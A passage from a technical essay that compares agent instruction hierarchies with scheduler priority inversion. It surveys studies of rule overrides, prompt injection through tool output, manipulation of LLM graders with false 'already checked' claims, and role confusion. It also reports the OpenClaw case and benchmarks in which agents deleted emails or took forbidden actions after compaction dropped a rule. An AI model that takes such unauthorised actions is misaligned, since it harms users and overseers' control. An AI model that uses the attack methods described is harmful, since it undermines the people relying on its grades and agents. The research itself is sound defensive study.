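The formula has no term for time, so it leaves out blocking and indirect inversion. In an indirect inversion, the third party only has to run ahead of the lock holder. It need not rank between the other two, though M did in the three-task case. In the PostgreSQL example that Bilodeau-Savaria and Scherzinger studied, the task that starved the lock holder was time-sensitive, like the waiting task. In a scaffold with queues like AgentRM's, ordinary user messages could delay a subagent this way. AgentRM periodically promotes long-running tasks, which should keep such a delay from lasting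 indefinitely.

### Why an override is a different fault

Suppose H and M are both ready to run and neither needs a lock, so nothing is blocking H, but the scheduler runs M. Either the scheduler has a bug or someone assigned the wrong priorities, and an engineer would fix whichever is wrong. An override is this kind of fault, because the model has both instructions in its context and acts on the wrong one.

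In a priority inversion, the scheduler follows its rules correctly. At 3 ms in the three-task case, H cannot run and M outranks L, so the scheduler runs M. H is delayed for a long time because it depends on L and the rules ignore that dependency. Priority inheritance works by making the rules account for it.

Fixing one fault therefore leaves the other in place. A model that resolved every conflict correctly still could not obey an order that the scaffold had not delivered, and a model that received every order immediately might still disobey one. Of the four failures, only blocking and indirect inversion match what scheduler designers mean by priority inversion. Displacement is closer to a memory-management fault in which a system discards data that a program still needs.

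Engineers often use the term more loosely. *Stakeholder Prompt Conflicts*, an engineering blog post, applies it to Air Canada's chatbot, which invented a refund policy for bereavement fares that a court then held the airline to. According to the post, the system prompt told the chatbot to be helpful, the airline's policy was to follow documented rules, and the model favoured helpfulness. This account describes no task waiting for another, and it is doubtful that it describes an override either, since both instructions came from the airline. If the policy was in the prompt, two rules of the same rank conflicted. If it was not, the model lacked an instruction it needed. The post cites no evidence of what the prompt contained.

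### Where the comparison fails

OpenAI describes its chain of command as a framework for deciding which instructions should apply. A scheduler instead decides when each task runs, and is meant to run all of them eventually. When H preempts M, M loses a few milliseconds and then finishes its work in full. An instruction that loses a conflict of authority is not carried out later. If the coding agent posted the flaw after finishing everything else, it would break the operator's rule just as badly as if it had posted the flaw first. The guide's request applies only if the operator withdraws the rule.

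Engineers measure a priority inversion in milliseconds and can limit it to a duration the system tolerates, as the blocking term *B*ᵢ does in the schedulability test. An override either happens or does not, so researchers count how often overrides occur, and shortening waits would not change that count.

The two rankings can also put tasks in opposite orders without anything going wrong. For example, an operator's standing instruction to delete old logs every week has more authority than a user's question, but the deletion can wait until the evening and the question needs an answer now. The scaffold should rank this work by urgency and answer the question first. Authority matters only if the user asks for something that the operator has forbidden.

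Conflicts between instructions also depend on meaning, so a model has to interpret two instructions to tell whether they conflict. An operating system can tell whether two tasks need the same lock by comparing two identifiers. Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, points out that the words "ignore the previous instruction" may be a user's command or a quotation that someone wants the model to analyse. Likewise, a rule not to reveal a token "unless the administrator asks" permits disclosure only if an administrator has actually asked.

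A language model can misjudge such cases even when it is given the expected behaviour, whereas a lock manager never has to make this kind of judgement. Reynolds had a model grade 54 responses to 18 test items and gave it the expected behaviour for each item. The grader matched none of Reynolds's labels on the responses Reynolds had marked as risky or partial successes. The set was small, and one person did all the labelling.

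### The map of 116 mechanisms

An ordinary scheduler does not read the data that its tasks process, so no weather reading from the ASI/MET task could have changed the order in which Pathfinder's computer ran its tasks. An agent's model, by contrast, picks the next action from everything in its input, including web pages and files that strangers wrote. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Ring-0 by Default* that outside data can therefore add work to the agent's queue, which in an operating system only the kernel, the trusted core, can do. They identify this as the mechanism behind prompt injection through material that an agent reads. In Reynolds's terms, the text causes the action without being authorised to direct it.

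Li, Huang and colleagues reached this point by comparing agents with operating systems one mechanism at a time. They first listed 116 mechanisms in 19 groups from standard operating-system textbooks. Because the list came from outside the research on agents, it included protections that agents lack altogether. For each mechanism they then looked for a counterpart in the documentation of five products, in the source code where it was open, and in research from 2022 to 2026. The products were Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, OpenHands and AutoGPT. Each mechanism received at least one of these verdicts:

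- Isomorphic (11 mechanisms): the agent's version works essentially as the operating system's does, so existing defences carry over. Reading a file is an example.
- Degraded (26): the function exists, but its protection depends on the model obeying its prompt, or on a check that another route avoids.
- Missing (65): the team found no counterpart.
- Mutated (14): a counterpart exists but behaves so differently that the usual reasoning fails. Resuming a session, for example, restores its text but not its live state.
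- Novel (9): the problem has no precedent in operating systems. Tokens, for instance, are both a computing resource and a bill to pay. All nine of these mechanisms also carry another verdict, which is why the other counts already add up to 116.

The team distinguished isomorphic mechanisms from degraded ones by asking whether a reference monitor enforces them. A reference monitor checks every access, cannot be bypassed or altered, and is simple enough to verify. A rule that exists only in the system prompt does not meet this standard.

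None of the five scheduling mechanisms is classed as isomorphic. The scheduling policy is classed as both mutated and novel because the model chooses what happens next. The team leaves the model and its context window off the map because it treats them as the agent's processor, so the model is both processor and scheduler. The map shows no counterpart for preemption and no locks to keep parallel tool calls or agents from writing to the same file at once.

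One entry covers both priority and priority inversion, and gives "prompt emphasis" as their agent counterpart. The consequence it lists is that an agent can delay safety checks until after long tasks without anyone noticing. In these agents, the nearest thing to a scheduler's priority number is wording, such as an instruction in capitals to do something first. Under the team's definitions, priority is therefore a degraded mechanism, because the emphasis works only when the model follows it.

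The deferral is hard to see because nothing outside the model tracks what is due. On Pathfinder, the bc_sched task detected missed deadlines. Li, Huang and colleagues found no such watchdog in the agents and no independent test of completion, so a task ends when the model determines that it is done.

The verdict on priority is one of 84 that the team argued from the products' documentation and design, without an experiment. The team tested 25 other mechanisms and relied on other people's measurements, attacks or documentation for ten, including three that it also tested. The tests changed two of the 25 verdicts, so the untested ones deserve some caution. The team accepts that one counterexample in code would overturn a verdict of "degraded".

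AgentRM is a partial counterexample, because its code keeps the queues in order whatever the prompt emphasises. The entry therefore describes the products surveyed, not a limit on what an agent can have. But AgentRM orders only whole tasks, so its queues do not affect whether a model puts off a safety check within a single task.

### Five hard cases

Whether a deferred safety check is a priority inversion depends on why the agent deferred it. Suppose the operator tells the coding agent to scan its changes for leaked passwords, the user asks for a large rewrite, and time runs out before the scan. If the rewrite was a single tool call that the scaffold could not interrupt, it blocked the scan, and this is a priority inversion. If the model could have paused the rewrite at any point to run the scanner, nothing blocked the scan, and this is a different failure. In that case, if the operator asked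 for a scan after every file, the agent overrode that rule in favour of the user's request. If the operator asked only for a scan before the end of the job, the two instructions were compatible, and the agent planned badly.

A user's formatting request can lead an agent to omit a warning that the operator requires. Suppose the operator wants a warning with every command that deletes data, and the user asks for "one line, only the command". An agent that leaves out the warning has overridden the operator's instruction, even though the user never mentioned warnings. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* defines an instruction as the smallest unit of command that influences the model, which helps here because the user's request can then be treated as two instructions. "Only the command" conflicts with the operator's rule, but "one line" does not, because a short warning fits on the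 same line as a comment. If the user had asked only for one line, an agent that left out the warning would be disobeying the operator without any conflict between instructions.

The warning's rank also matters, because if it were only a default that users may switch off, the agent would be right to drop it. *Control Illusion* tested six models and found that they favour some kinds of constraint whatever rank the prompt assigns, and that they are inconsistent even in simple formatting conflicts. An agent may therefore follow a formatting rule because of its content, regardless of who wrote it.

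Kariyappa and Suh use an email to show how a tool result can become something the agent should act on. A system prompt forbids sharing project details outside the company, and an outsider emails to ask when the next model will come out. If the user has asked for a summary of new emails, the question is only data to report, and an agent that answers it exceeds the user's request. If the user has asked the agent to respond to new emails, the same question counts as an instruction, and the agent can reply without overriding the system prompt. Revealing the release date would override it, because the user cannot authorise what the system prompt forbids, but the agent can decline to give the date in its reply.

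The formula removes an instruction only when a strictly higher-ranked one conflicts with it, so it keeps both rules when two of equal rank conflict. The agent can follow either without committing an override. A scheduler can let two tasks of equal priority take turns until both have finished, but an agent can't both publish a flaw and keep it private. OpenAI resolves such conflicts in favour of the later message, and tells the model to default to inaction when two root-level principles conflict. Neither rule covers a conflict between two lines of the same system prompt.

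*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes such a clash. One section of an agent's prompt began with an emphatic instruction to read a reference file before continuing. In four test cases the agent had no file access and kept trying to read the file until it timed out. An automatic optimiser added a plain line at the end of the section telling the agent not to call file tools when they were unavailable, which fixed two of the cases. Moving nearly the same content to the top, under a heading that declared it an override, fixed all four.

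The paper credits both the new position and the explicit statement of precedence, but both changed at once, so the result cannot show how much each contributed. Its explanation, that the agent began the file call before reaching the later line, is hard to reconcile with the fact that a language model processes the whole prompt before it produces anything. Still, the agent's behaviour depended on details of layout and wording that have nothing to do with authority.

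Finally, suppose the parent agent asks a subagent to document the login code and does not pass on the operator's rule about flaws. The subagent finds the flaw, reads the contributor guide and posts a public report. Nothing in the subagent's context conflicts with the request to publish, so the subagent has not overridden any instruction, and nothing has had to wait. There was no displacement in the subagent either, because the rule was never in its context. The parent is at fault. If compaction had already removed the rule from the parent's context, the parent's failure is displacement. If the parent still had the rule and wrote a careless brief, the failure is a delegation error that none of the four terms covers.

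## How a lower-authority instruction wins inside the model

An agent's log can show that an override happened, but not why. To find out why, Kariyappa and Suh divided the model's work into three stages: identifying the instructions that bear on its next action, resolving any conflict between them, and carrying out that decision in its text or actions.

### Three places to fail

Suppose the coding agent has just found the security flaw. The operator's rule about internal reporting is at the top of its context, and the contributor guide's request for a public post is near the end. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and this reasoning trace gives some indication of where a decision went wrong.

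- **Identification failure:** The trace mentions the flaw and the guide's request but never the operator's rule, and it concludes that the agent should open a public issue.
- **Conflict resolution failure:** The trace mentions both instructions and reaches the wrong decision. The model may miss the fact that they conflict, mistake the guide for something the user wrote, or decide that a project's own policy outranks the operator.
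- **Realisation failure:** The trace correctly concludes that the flaw must stay internal. The agent reports it to the internal address, then pushes a public commit whose message explains what the flaw was.

The flaw becomes public in all three cases, so a test of the outcome alone gives them the same score. Kariyappa and Suh assign each case to the earliest stage that failed.

### Which stage fails in which model

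The examples come from IHEval, a 2025 benchmark that gives a model instructions from two sources that either agree or conflict. The sources include system messages, user messages, conversation history and tool outputs. A program checks whether the model's answer follows the higher-ranking instruction. IHEval scores only the final answer. Much of the later work used it as the baseline.

Kariyappa and Suh took IHEval's conflicts between system and user messages and moved the two instructions apart. The system instruction came first and the conflicting user message last, with 0, 4 or 8 harmless exchanges in between. At each of these three depths, they ran two sets of examples:

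- 541 rule-following examples, in which the conflict is innocent. The two messages disagree about something like capitalisation, the number of bullet points or a required word.
- 1,860 safety examples, in which the user is an attacker who tries to take over the prompt or extract text that the system message protects.

The tested models were Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. After IHEval's program scored the answers, a language model discarded any failure unless the visible system instruction clearly implied that the answer was wrong. It then read the traces of the remaining failures and answered a set of questions that determined the stage at which each one occurred.

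Failures generally became more common as more exchanges separated the instructions, especially on the rule-following examples. Qwen failed mostly at conflict resolution when the instructions were adjacent, but mostly at identification as the exchanges accumulated. Gemma shifted in the same direction, though its overall failure rate stayed fairly low.

The attacks produced a different pattern. Gemma resisted nearly all of them at every depth. Qwen failed more often, mainly at conflict resolution, so its traces usually contained the right instructions but in the wrong order of priority. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed slightly more often as the conversation grew, and most of its failures were realisation failures.

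In one of the realisation failures, the model reasoned correctly but still broke a rule. The system message contained a secret code and an instruction never to include it in a response. The user asked for the system instructions rewritten in another format. The model's reasoning trace included the restriction, but its answer rewrote the instructions in full, including the code, because it had treated the request as a formatting job.

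A trace that names both instructions but misses the conflict between them is a resolution failure by definition, but the procedure that turned the judge's answers into final labels counts it as an identification failure. Some of the growth in identification failures may therefore come from models that recalled the system's rule but didn't notice that the user's request would break it.

### The English-or-French test

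A smaller experiment with Gemma shows that a model can have a rule available and not apply it. The system prompt was about a dozen lines of general advice, including an instruction to respond only in English. After some unrelated conversation, the user asked for the previous reply in French.

Gemma kept to English in 61.7% of cases with one exchange in between, and never with eight. Yet when asked in an added system message whether the user's request conflicted with a higher-ranking instruction, Gemma detected the conflict almost every time, at every length. After answering in French, it recognised nearly as reliably that the answer broke a rule.

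Every conversation in this test contained a conflict, so a model that always reported one would have scored perfectly. That probably doesn't explain the result, because Kariyappa and Suh built an input monitor on this finding and tested it with Gemma on the larger benchmark. Gemma flagged 539 of 541 rule-following conflicts and gave one needless warning on 541 compatible requests.

Distance had not erased the rule, since Gemma could still retrieve it when asked about it. An ordinary translation request did not trigger that retrieval. Compaction is different because it can remove the rule from the input, and asking about the rule cannot then recover it.

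The failures that appeared only as the conversation got longer count as displacement, even though the rule stayed in the text. The 38.3% of cases that failed after a single exchange look more like ordinary overrides.

### What a reasoning trace can show

Kariyappa and Suh treat the trace as fallible evidence of the computation behind a decision. A rule may influence the answer even if the trace never mentions it, and the trace may state the right conclusion but have little effect on what the model writes next.

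This matters most for realisation failures, because they are defined by a mismatch between the trace and the answer. In the secret code case, the model may have reached the right decision and then failed to carry it out correctly, or the computation that produced the answer may never have depended on the sentence about the code. Both explanations predict the same trace and answer, so telling them apart would require changing the trace in an experiment or examining the model's internal activity.

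The trace is more useful for comparing large groups of failures. If the operator's rule is missing from most failed traces in long conversations but present in most failed traces in short ones, something about the failures changes with length, even if no single trace is fully reliable.

### Many levels of authority

Kariyappa and Suh's examples each contain one conflict between two levels. A coding agent may have to handle instructions from more sources, such as an operator's rules, a user's request, instructions for a particular skill, and AGENTS.md files at several levels of a project. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* introduced ManyIH-Bench to test this situation. The benchmark has 853 tasks with up to 12 levels of authority, and none of the conflicts come from malicious instructions.

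Each instruction in the prompt has a numbered tag, and a rule at the top gives priority to the lower number in a conflict. The conflicting instructions are all in a single message, so the model cannot use role labels to rank them. The numbers are random, so the model can't succeed by favouring whatever comes first or last.

In the 427 coding tasks, the model writes a short Python program under 12 style instructions, some of which conflict. For example, one might require indents of two spaces, another four spaces and a third tabs. On average, six of the 12 instructions should take priority, and the model has to satisfy all of those. The other 426 tasks add conflicting instructions to prompts from 46 real agents, with up to seven levels of authority.

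Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing 42.7% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 passed 39.4%, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 33.2%, and the smallest model, Qwen3.5-4B, passed 4.1%.

These scores are low partly because a model passes a task only if it satisfies every winning instruction and, in the coding tasks, its program also works. A model that satisfied each of six instructions 87% of the time, independently, would pass only about 43% of tasks. The benchmark also contains some errors. Human checkers judged more than 80% of the test material sound, so even a perfect model might not reach 100%. The strict score still measures what an operator needs, because an agent with six binding rules has to follow all six.

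To see what extra levels do, the team built three versions of the coding tasks:

| Levels of authority | Conflicts per task | Winning instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | None | Same in all versions |
| 8 | 4 | Same in all versions |
| 12 | Up to 11 | Same in all versions |

Across six models, accuracy fell in 11 of the 12 steps from one version to the next. The drop from the easiest version to the hardest ranged from 6.8 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B to 24.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models had the same number of rules to satisfy in each version, so the extra difficulty came from working out which rules those were. However, the numbers of levels and conflicts rose together, so the experiment can't show which lowered accuracy more.

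Notation also affected accuracy. A second format keeps the same ranking of instructions, but the higher number wins. Switching to it lowered accuracy on the coding tasks by 8.4 points for GPT-5.4 and 8.0 for Claude Opus 4.6, but raised it by 5.9 for Qwen3.5-122B.

The team then shifted each number in the second format by up to three without changing the order. Overall accuracy changed by less than five points, but in five of six models, at least 8% of tasks switched between pass and fail. For GPT-5.4, the figure was 16.4%. Models vary from run to run, so some of these tasks might have switched even with identical prompts. Such shifts would not affect a scheduler, which only checks which of two numbers is larger.

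GPT-5.4's accuracy on the coding tasks rose from 15.5% with reasoning off to 60.9% at high effort. With reasoning off, the two Claude models worked through each conflict in the visible answer before writing the code. At low effort they stopped doing this and their accuracy fell, then recovered at medium and high effort. Writing out the conflicts therefore seems to affect the outcome, which is some reason to take reasoning traces seriously.

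Strong results on tests with two authority levels do not carry over to tests with many. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* notes that GPT-5 scored over 99% on two-level tests, such as resisting attempts to extract the system prompt, according to OpenAI's 2025 system card (the testing and safety report published with the model). The later GPT-5.4 scored 39.4% on ManyIH-Bench, which tests many levels. The tests differ too much for these scores to show a decline between the models. Both scores predate OpenAI's GPT-6 models.

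### The content of an instruction and the status of its source

A model may also follow an instruction because it is biased toward what the instruction asks for. *Control Illusion*, published in March 2026, measured this in six models from 2024: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two sizes of Llama 3.1 and a small Qwen 2.5. It combined 100 simple writing tasks with six pairs of incompatible constraints, such as "at least 300 words" and "less than 50 words". It tested each pair with one constraint in the system message and the other in the user message, then swapped them, which gave 1,200 prompts.

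When given one constraint at a time, the models followed it in 74.8% to 90.8% of responses. When the system and user messages conflicted, the models followed only the system message's constraint in 9.6% to 45.8% of responses, depending on the model. Larger models did not reliably do better, as GPT-4o averaged 40.8% and GPT-4o mini 45.8%.

To measure preferences for particular constraints, the team put both in the user message with no ranking. If *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the rates at which a model follows each constraint, its bias is

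(*R*₁ − *R*₂) / (*R*₁ + *R*₂).

The score is 0 if the model has no preference and 1 or −1 if it always follows the same constraint. At 0.5, the model follows one constraint three times as often as the other, and many of the measured biases were larger. All six models preferred lowercase to capitals, texts of at least ten sentences to shorter ones, and leaving keywords out to including them. Other preferences varied by model. For example, Qwen strongly favoured short answers, and the smaller Llama strongly favoured long ones.

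A model with a strong bias can look obedient when the system message happens to require what the model would have done anyway. An operator who tests an agent only with a rule it already tends to follow may therefore overestimate how well it defers to the operator's authority.

The models mentioned the conflict in at most 20.3% of responses, and even then they sometimes made the wrong choice. When the smaller Llama pointed out the conflict, it still followed only the user's constraint about half the time. GPT-4o did this in 0.7% of such responses, which the team attributes to OpenAI's training on the instruction hierarchy.

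*Control Illusion* also looks at the responses that satisfy exactly one constraint and reports how often that is the higher-ranking one. It calls a score of zero "complete priority inversion". These failures are all overrides, not priority inversions in the scheduling sense.

The team then replaced the role labels with signs of social status. They put both constraints in one user message and attributed them to a chief executive and an intern, a paper in *Nature* and a personal blog, or a majority and a minority of experts. The table gives the percentage of responses that followed the constraint with the higher rank or status.

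| Model | System over user | Chief executive over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10.1 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 47.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.3 | 26.6 | 27.6 | 53.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 42.7 | 56.2 | 57.6 | 61.5 |

Every form of status outperformed the role labels in every model. The team suggests that models learn social hierarchies from the vast amount of ordinary text they train on first, but learn the system and user roles mainly in later training.

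However, the comparison is better evidence that the system role had little influence on these models than that social status had a lot. Each constraint appeared on both sides, so a model that ignored status could still follow the chief executive's constraint in up to half of its responses. Only four of the nine status figures are above 50%. In one case, the order also mattered, and Claude followed the majority in 75.6% of responses with one ordering and 30.8% with the other.

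*It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) found that models generally abandoned their answers to factual questions more often as the user claimed more expertise. In GPT-5.4, the claim changed only how sharply the model's tendency to give way rose with its uncertainty. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) discusses another study that found almost no effect from claimed expertise, with differences of at most 4.4%. It argues that models respond to recognised positions, such as board-certified physician, rather than to the skill levels that study described. This work concerns beliefs, not instructions, but it suggests that models since 2024 are still sensitive to status.

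The coding agent's model may give a contributor guide too much weight if the guide is written in the voice of "the security team" or "the project's maintainers", even though those words do not change the guide's authority.

### Instructions in tool output

The contributor guide reaches the agent through a tool, and models handle conflicts with tool output less well than conflicts between system and user messages. *IH-Benchmark*, from the security company HiddenLayer, compares the two kinds of conflict. It reuses some of IHEval's tool conflicts, in which the calls and results are written in advance, and adds simulators for a coding agent, a shop assistant and a health support agent. In the simulators, the model chooses its own tool calls, which are then carried out, and their effects last for the rest of the task.

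The benchmark has 2,323 conflict scenarios, and the team ran each one five times on 32 model configurations. In the tool scenarios, the content that a tool returns contains a planted instruction, as in a prompt injection. Most of these instructions ask for something harmless, such as a reply in another language, which helps to distinguish following the hierarchy from general caution about dangerous requests.

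On average, the models followed the higher-ranking instruction in 84.6% of system–user conflicts and 69.6% of user–tool conflicts. They passed 96.6% and 98.3% of the corresponding control scenarios without a conflict, so the failures came mainly from the conflicts.

Models that handled system–user conflicts well did not always handle tool output well. Grok 4.20 scored 92.7% on system–user conflicts but 61.2% on tool output, and Qwen 3 235B scored 60.4% and 5.4%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.1% on system–user conflicts and resisted every instruction planted in tool output across all five runs.

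The model with that perfect score passed only a third of the tasks in ManyIH-Bench. Grading explains part of the gap, because *IH-Benchmark* tests one requirement at a time. The tasks also require different abilities. A model can pass a tool scenario by treating everything a tool returns as information, even when it contains instructions. The coding agent can't do that, because it should follow the guide's commit format but decline its request to publish. ManyIH-Bench comes closer to testing this kind of choice, but it gives the model each instruction's rank, which the coding agent has to work out itself.

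Models that resisted planted instructions usually finished the user's task. The team examined 10,000 passing responses to tool conflicts and judged the task fully complete in 79% of them and substantially complete in another 17%.

The models were better at refusing unauthorised actions than at keeping their answers free of outside influence. In the tool scenarios, average compliance was 80.3% for restrictions on disclosing information and 77.7% for restrictions on actions, but only 49.8% for requirements on the format and language of the answer. A planted instruction to close someone else's support ticket failed 94% of the time, while one to change the language of the reply succeeded more often than not. Developers may have concentrated their training on the more harmful cases. If so, the better scores partly reflect familiarity with certain attacks rather than a general tendency to follow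 higher-authority instructions.

In conflicts between the system and the user, average compliance was 85.8% when the user directly asked for something forbidden and 83.1% when an ordinary-looking request would have broken the rule as a side effect. Grok 4.20's compliance fell more, from 96.3% to 86.3%. When the request is indirect, the model has to detect the conflict itself, as Gemma had to with the request for French.

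### When the lowest rank earns more trust

Since tool output has the lowest rank, a developer might expect that labeling text as tool output makes it safer. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (Gros and Gleave, 2026) tests this idea on models that grade other models' answers. The answer to be graded is untrusted because whoever wrote it may be trying to manipulate the grade. The paper compares prompts that place the answer in the user message with prompts that present it as the result of a made-up tool call.

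Gros and Gleave tested seven models on three grading tasks. For each combination of model, task and prompt layout, automated attackers ran 18 searches for text that would win an undeserved grade. The researchers then tried the best text from each search on 60 new questions. Every layout therefore faced a similar amount of attack effort.

The tool label raised the attackers' success rate in 29 of 60 comparisons and lowered it in one, and the other 30 were inconclusive. The effect was clearest when the model had to mark answers to school mathematics problems as correct or incorrect. On that task, attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 28% of the time with everything in the user message and 60% of the time with the tool label. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the rate rose from 43% to 91%.

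Even when the system message warned GPT-5.4 that the answer was untrusted and might be manipulative, attacks succeeded 63% of the time when the answer was in a tool result, compared with 2% when it was in the user message.

Gros and Gleave describe the result as an apparent inversion of the instruction hierarchy. They suspect that training is responsible, because tools are usually a reliable source of facts in training examples. Many of the successful attacks combined an order with a false report that the answer had already passed a check.

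A tool result has no authority to tell the model what to do, but the model has good reason to believe most tool results, such as the output of a calculator. A single label therefore has to convey both that the model should not take orders from the text and that the text is probably true. Some failures come from believing false information rather than from an override. For example, a grader deceived by a false report may give the wrong mark even though it respected the hierarchy.

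Most of the models ran without extended reasoning, which probably made the problem worse. When Gros and Gleave replayed the mathematics attacks on GPT-5.4-mini at medium reasoning effort, the disadvantage of the tool label disappeared, although 27% of the attacks on that layout still worked. They didn't search for new attacks, so a determined attacker might do better.

### How models represent roles

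A model can follow a role label only if the label affects its internal activity strongly enough. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured this effect in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* using linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict some property of the text from a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes each token).

In ordinary conversations, users' messages look different from tool results, so a probe trained on those conversations might learn to recognise style instead of the label. Ye and colleagues avoided this by wrapping each passage of web text in five labels in turn: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. The words were identical under every label, so the probe could learn only the label's effect on the activations.

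They then applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. With the correct labels, the probe classified the model's reasoning as reasoning with an average probability of 85%. This was still 83% when they removed every label, and 85% when they labelled the whole conversation as user text. In the last case, the probability that the reasoning was user text was only 2%.

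The same happened with text written in the style of a user and labelled as tool output. Across four models, the probe gave a probability of between 76% and 88% that the text came from a user, and below 20% that it came from a tool. The probe had learned only from labels, yet it responded mainly to style. Ye and colleagues conclude that models encode label and style as one signal, and that style prevails when the two conflict. They call this role confusion.

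In Kariyappa and Suh's scheme, role confusion would lead to a conflict resolution failure. The model finds both instructions but attributes one to the wrong source, then ranks them based on that mistake. In the coding example, the model may internally treat a guide as something the user said because the guide addresses its reader directly, as a user would.

Role confusion also predicted which attacks would work. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a private file, Ye and colleagues measured role confusion before the model had produced any output. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the least confusion and 70% in the group with the most.

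The correlation could arise if some other feature of the text caused both the confusion and the success, but a further experiment supports a causal role for style. In that experiment, which used text that imitated a model's own reasoning, paraphrasing the text to remove its characteristic phrasing but keep its argument cut the success rate from 61% to 10%.

Probes of this kind are less dependable as detectors. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) adapted them to look for injected text in a Qwen and a Gemma model, using harmless text built from matching templates for comparison. The four results ranged from 0.63 to 0.82 in AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect). The experiment was exploratory, and it does not directly test Ye and colleagues' result because it measured how much the text resembled a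 system message rather than a user message.

Role confusion can explain why a tool label gives so little protection, but not why the label made Gros and Gleave's attacks more successful. If models responded only to style, attacks should work about equally well with or without the label. GPT-5.4 instead treated the text as more reliable when it was labeled as a tool result, which fits better with the suggestion that models learn to treat tool results as facts.

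## How higher-authority instructions are lost during long runs

An agent can follow a rule for an hour and then break it because the rule is no longer in its input. Suppose an engineer starts by telling a coding agent to tidy the login code and not to change anything in the payments folder. Under the project's contributor guide, anyone who renames a function should update every file that calls it. The engineer's instruction has higher authority than the guide, so if a payments file calls a renamed function, the agent should leave that file unchanged and tell the engineer.

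The rule can disappear as follows:

1. The engineer states the rule once, in about a dozen words.
2. The agent works. Each file it reads, each test log and each of its own messages adds text to the context.
3. The context fills up. Scaffolds usually compact at about 90–95% of the context window, according to Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*.
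4. The scaffold asks a model to summarise the session, discards the history, and starts a new context from the system prompt and the summary. The summary lists the renamed function and the files still to update, but omits the payments rule.
5. The agent continues from the summary and edits the payments files, as the guide asks.

The last step displaces the operator's rule about security flaws but does not override it. The rule is still in force because it is in the system prompt.

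The agent has less room than the advertised window suggests. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Ghost in the Context*, defines the effective budget as

*B* = *W* − *T*(overhead) − *T*(output),

where *W* is the context window, the overhead is the system prompt, tool descriptions and final request, and the last term is space reserved for the reply. With a window of 200,000 tokens, 30,000 of overhead and 20,000 for the reply, 150,000 tokens remain for everything else, including the engineer's rule.

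A summary can also distort a rule without dropping it. It might turn the ban into advice to "be careful with payments", which Santos-Grueiro calls semantic weakening, or attach the ban to the wrong folder, which is misbinding.

### Accumulated text and medium-priority tasks

The test logs and file listings resemble M in the three-task case. M never uses the lock, but it takes processor time that L needs before H can continue. Similarly, the logs are unrelated to payments but take up space needed for the rule. In both cases, the harm grows with the amount of unrelated work, even though none of that work violates an instruction.

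A rule deleted during compaction does not return on its own, unlike a blocked high-priority task (H), which stays in the scheduler's queue and runs once the medium- and low-priority tasks (M and L) have finished. Compaction leaves the context nearly empty, so there is room for the rule again, but it stays missing until someone restates it or the agent finds it in a file. Priority inheritance can't help either, because the scaffold has no record that the rule is waiting.

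### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on alignment at Meta, described losing control of an OpenClaw agent, a personal assistant that ran on Yue's computer. As Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune*, Yue had told the agent to ask for confirmation before acting. This had worked for weeks on a test inbox. On Yue's real inbox, the agent began deleting emails without asking, and messages telling it to stop did not stop it in time.

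In a post quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue wrote that the real inbox "was too huge and triggered compaction", during which the agent lost the original instruction. This is Yue's own diagnosis. Yue had also deleted the "be proactive" instructions from the agent's files beforehand, but could not rule out having missed one.

Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails. Willison (2026) describes a screenshot of the agent's commands, one of which was meant to trash everything dated before 15 February that was not on a keep list.

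In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether compaction could cause such a failure. They asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act until the user said so. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the scaffold compacted it, and a scripted message then told the agent to continue but did not authorise any deletion.

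Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30. The rule appeared in 25 of the 100 summaries. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions and in 28 of the 75 where the summary omitted the rule.

When the researchers restated the rule in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. These were overrides because the rule was in the latest user message. The summaries may have contributed, since at least one described the job as deleting promotional and spam emails instead of suggesting deletions.

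### Governance Decay

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measures displacement most directly. Each test session starts with a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company. The agent then does some harmless work, the scaffold compacts the history, and a user makes a request that would break the rule, such as sending a contract to an outside lawyer. A program checks the agent's final tool call for the forbidden effect.

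Chen ran nine such tasks on seven models under seven conditions, three times each, for a total of 1,323 sessions. The table shows the percentage of sessions in which the agent took the forbidden action.

| Model | No rule given | Rule still in context | After compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37 | 0 | 59 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48 | 0 | 59 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56 | 0 | 41 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 0 | 30 |
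| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 0 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63 | 0 | 4 |
| GLM-5.1 | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 47 | 0 | 30 |

DeepSeek and Kimi did the forbidden task more often after compaction than when they had never been given a rule against it. Chen suggests that the summary makes the task look normal. Each figure is based on 27 sessions, and the gaps are six sessions and three, so they could be due to chance.

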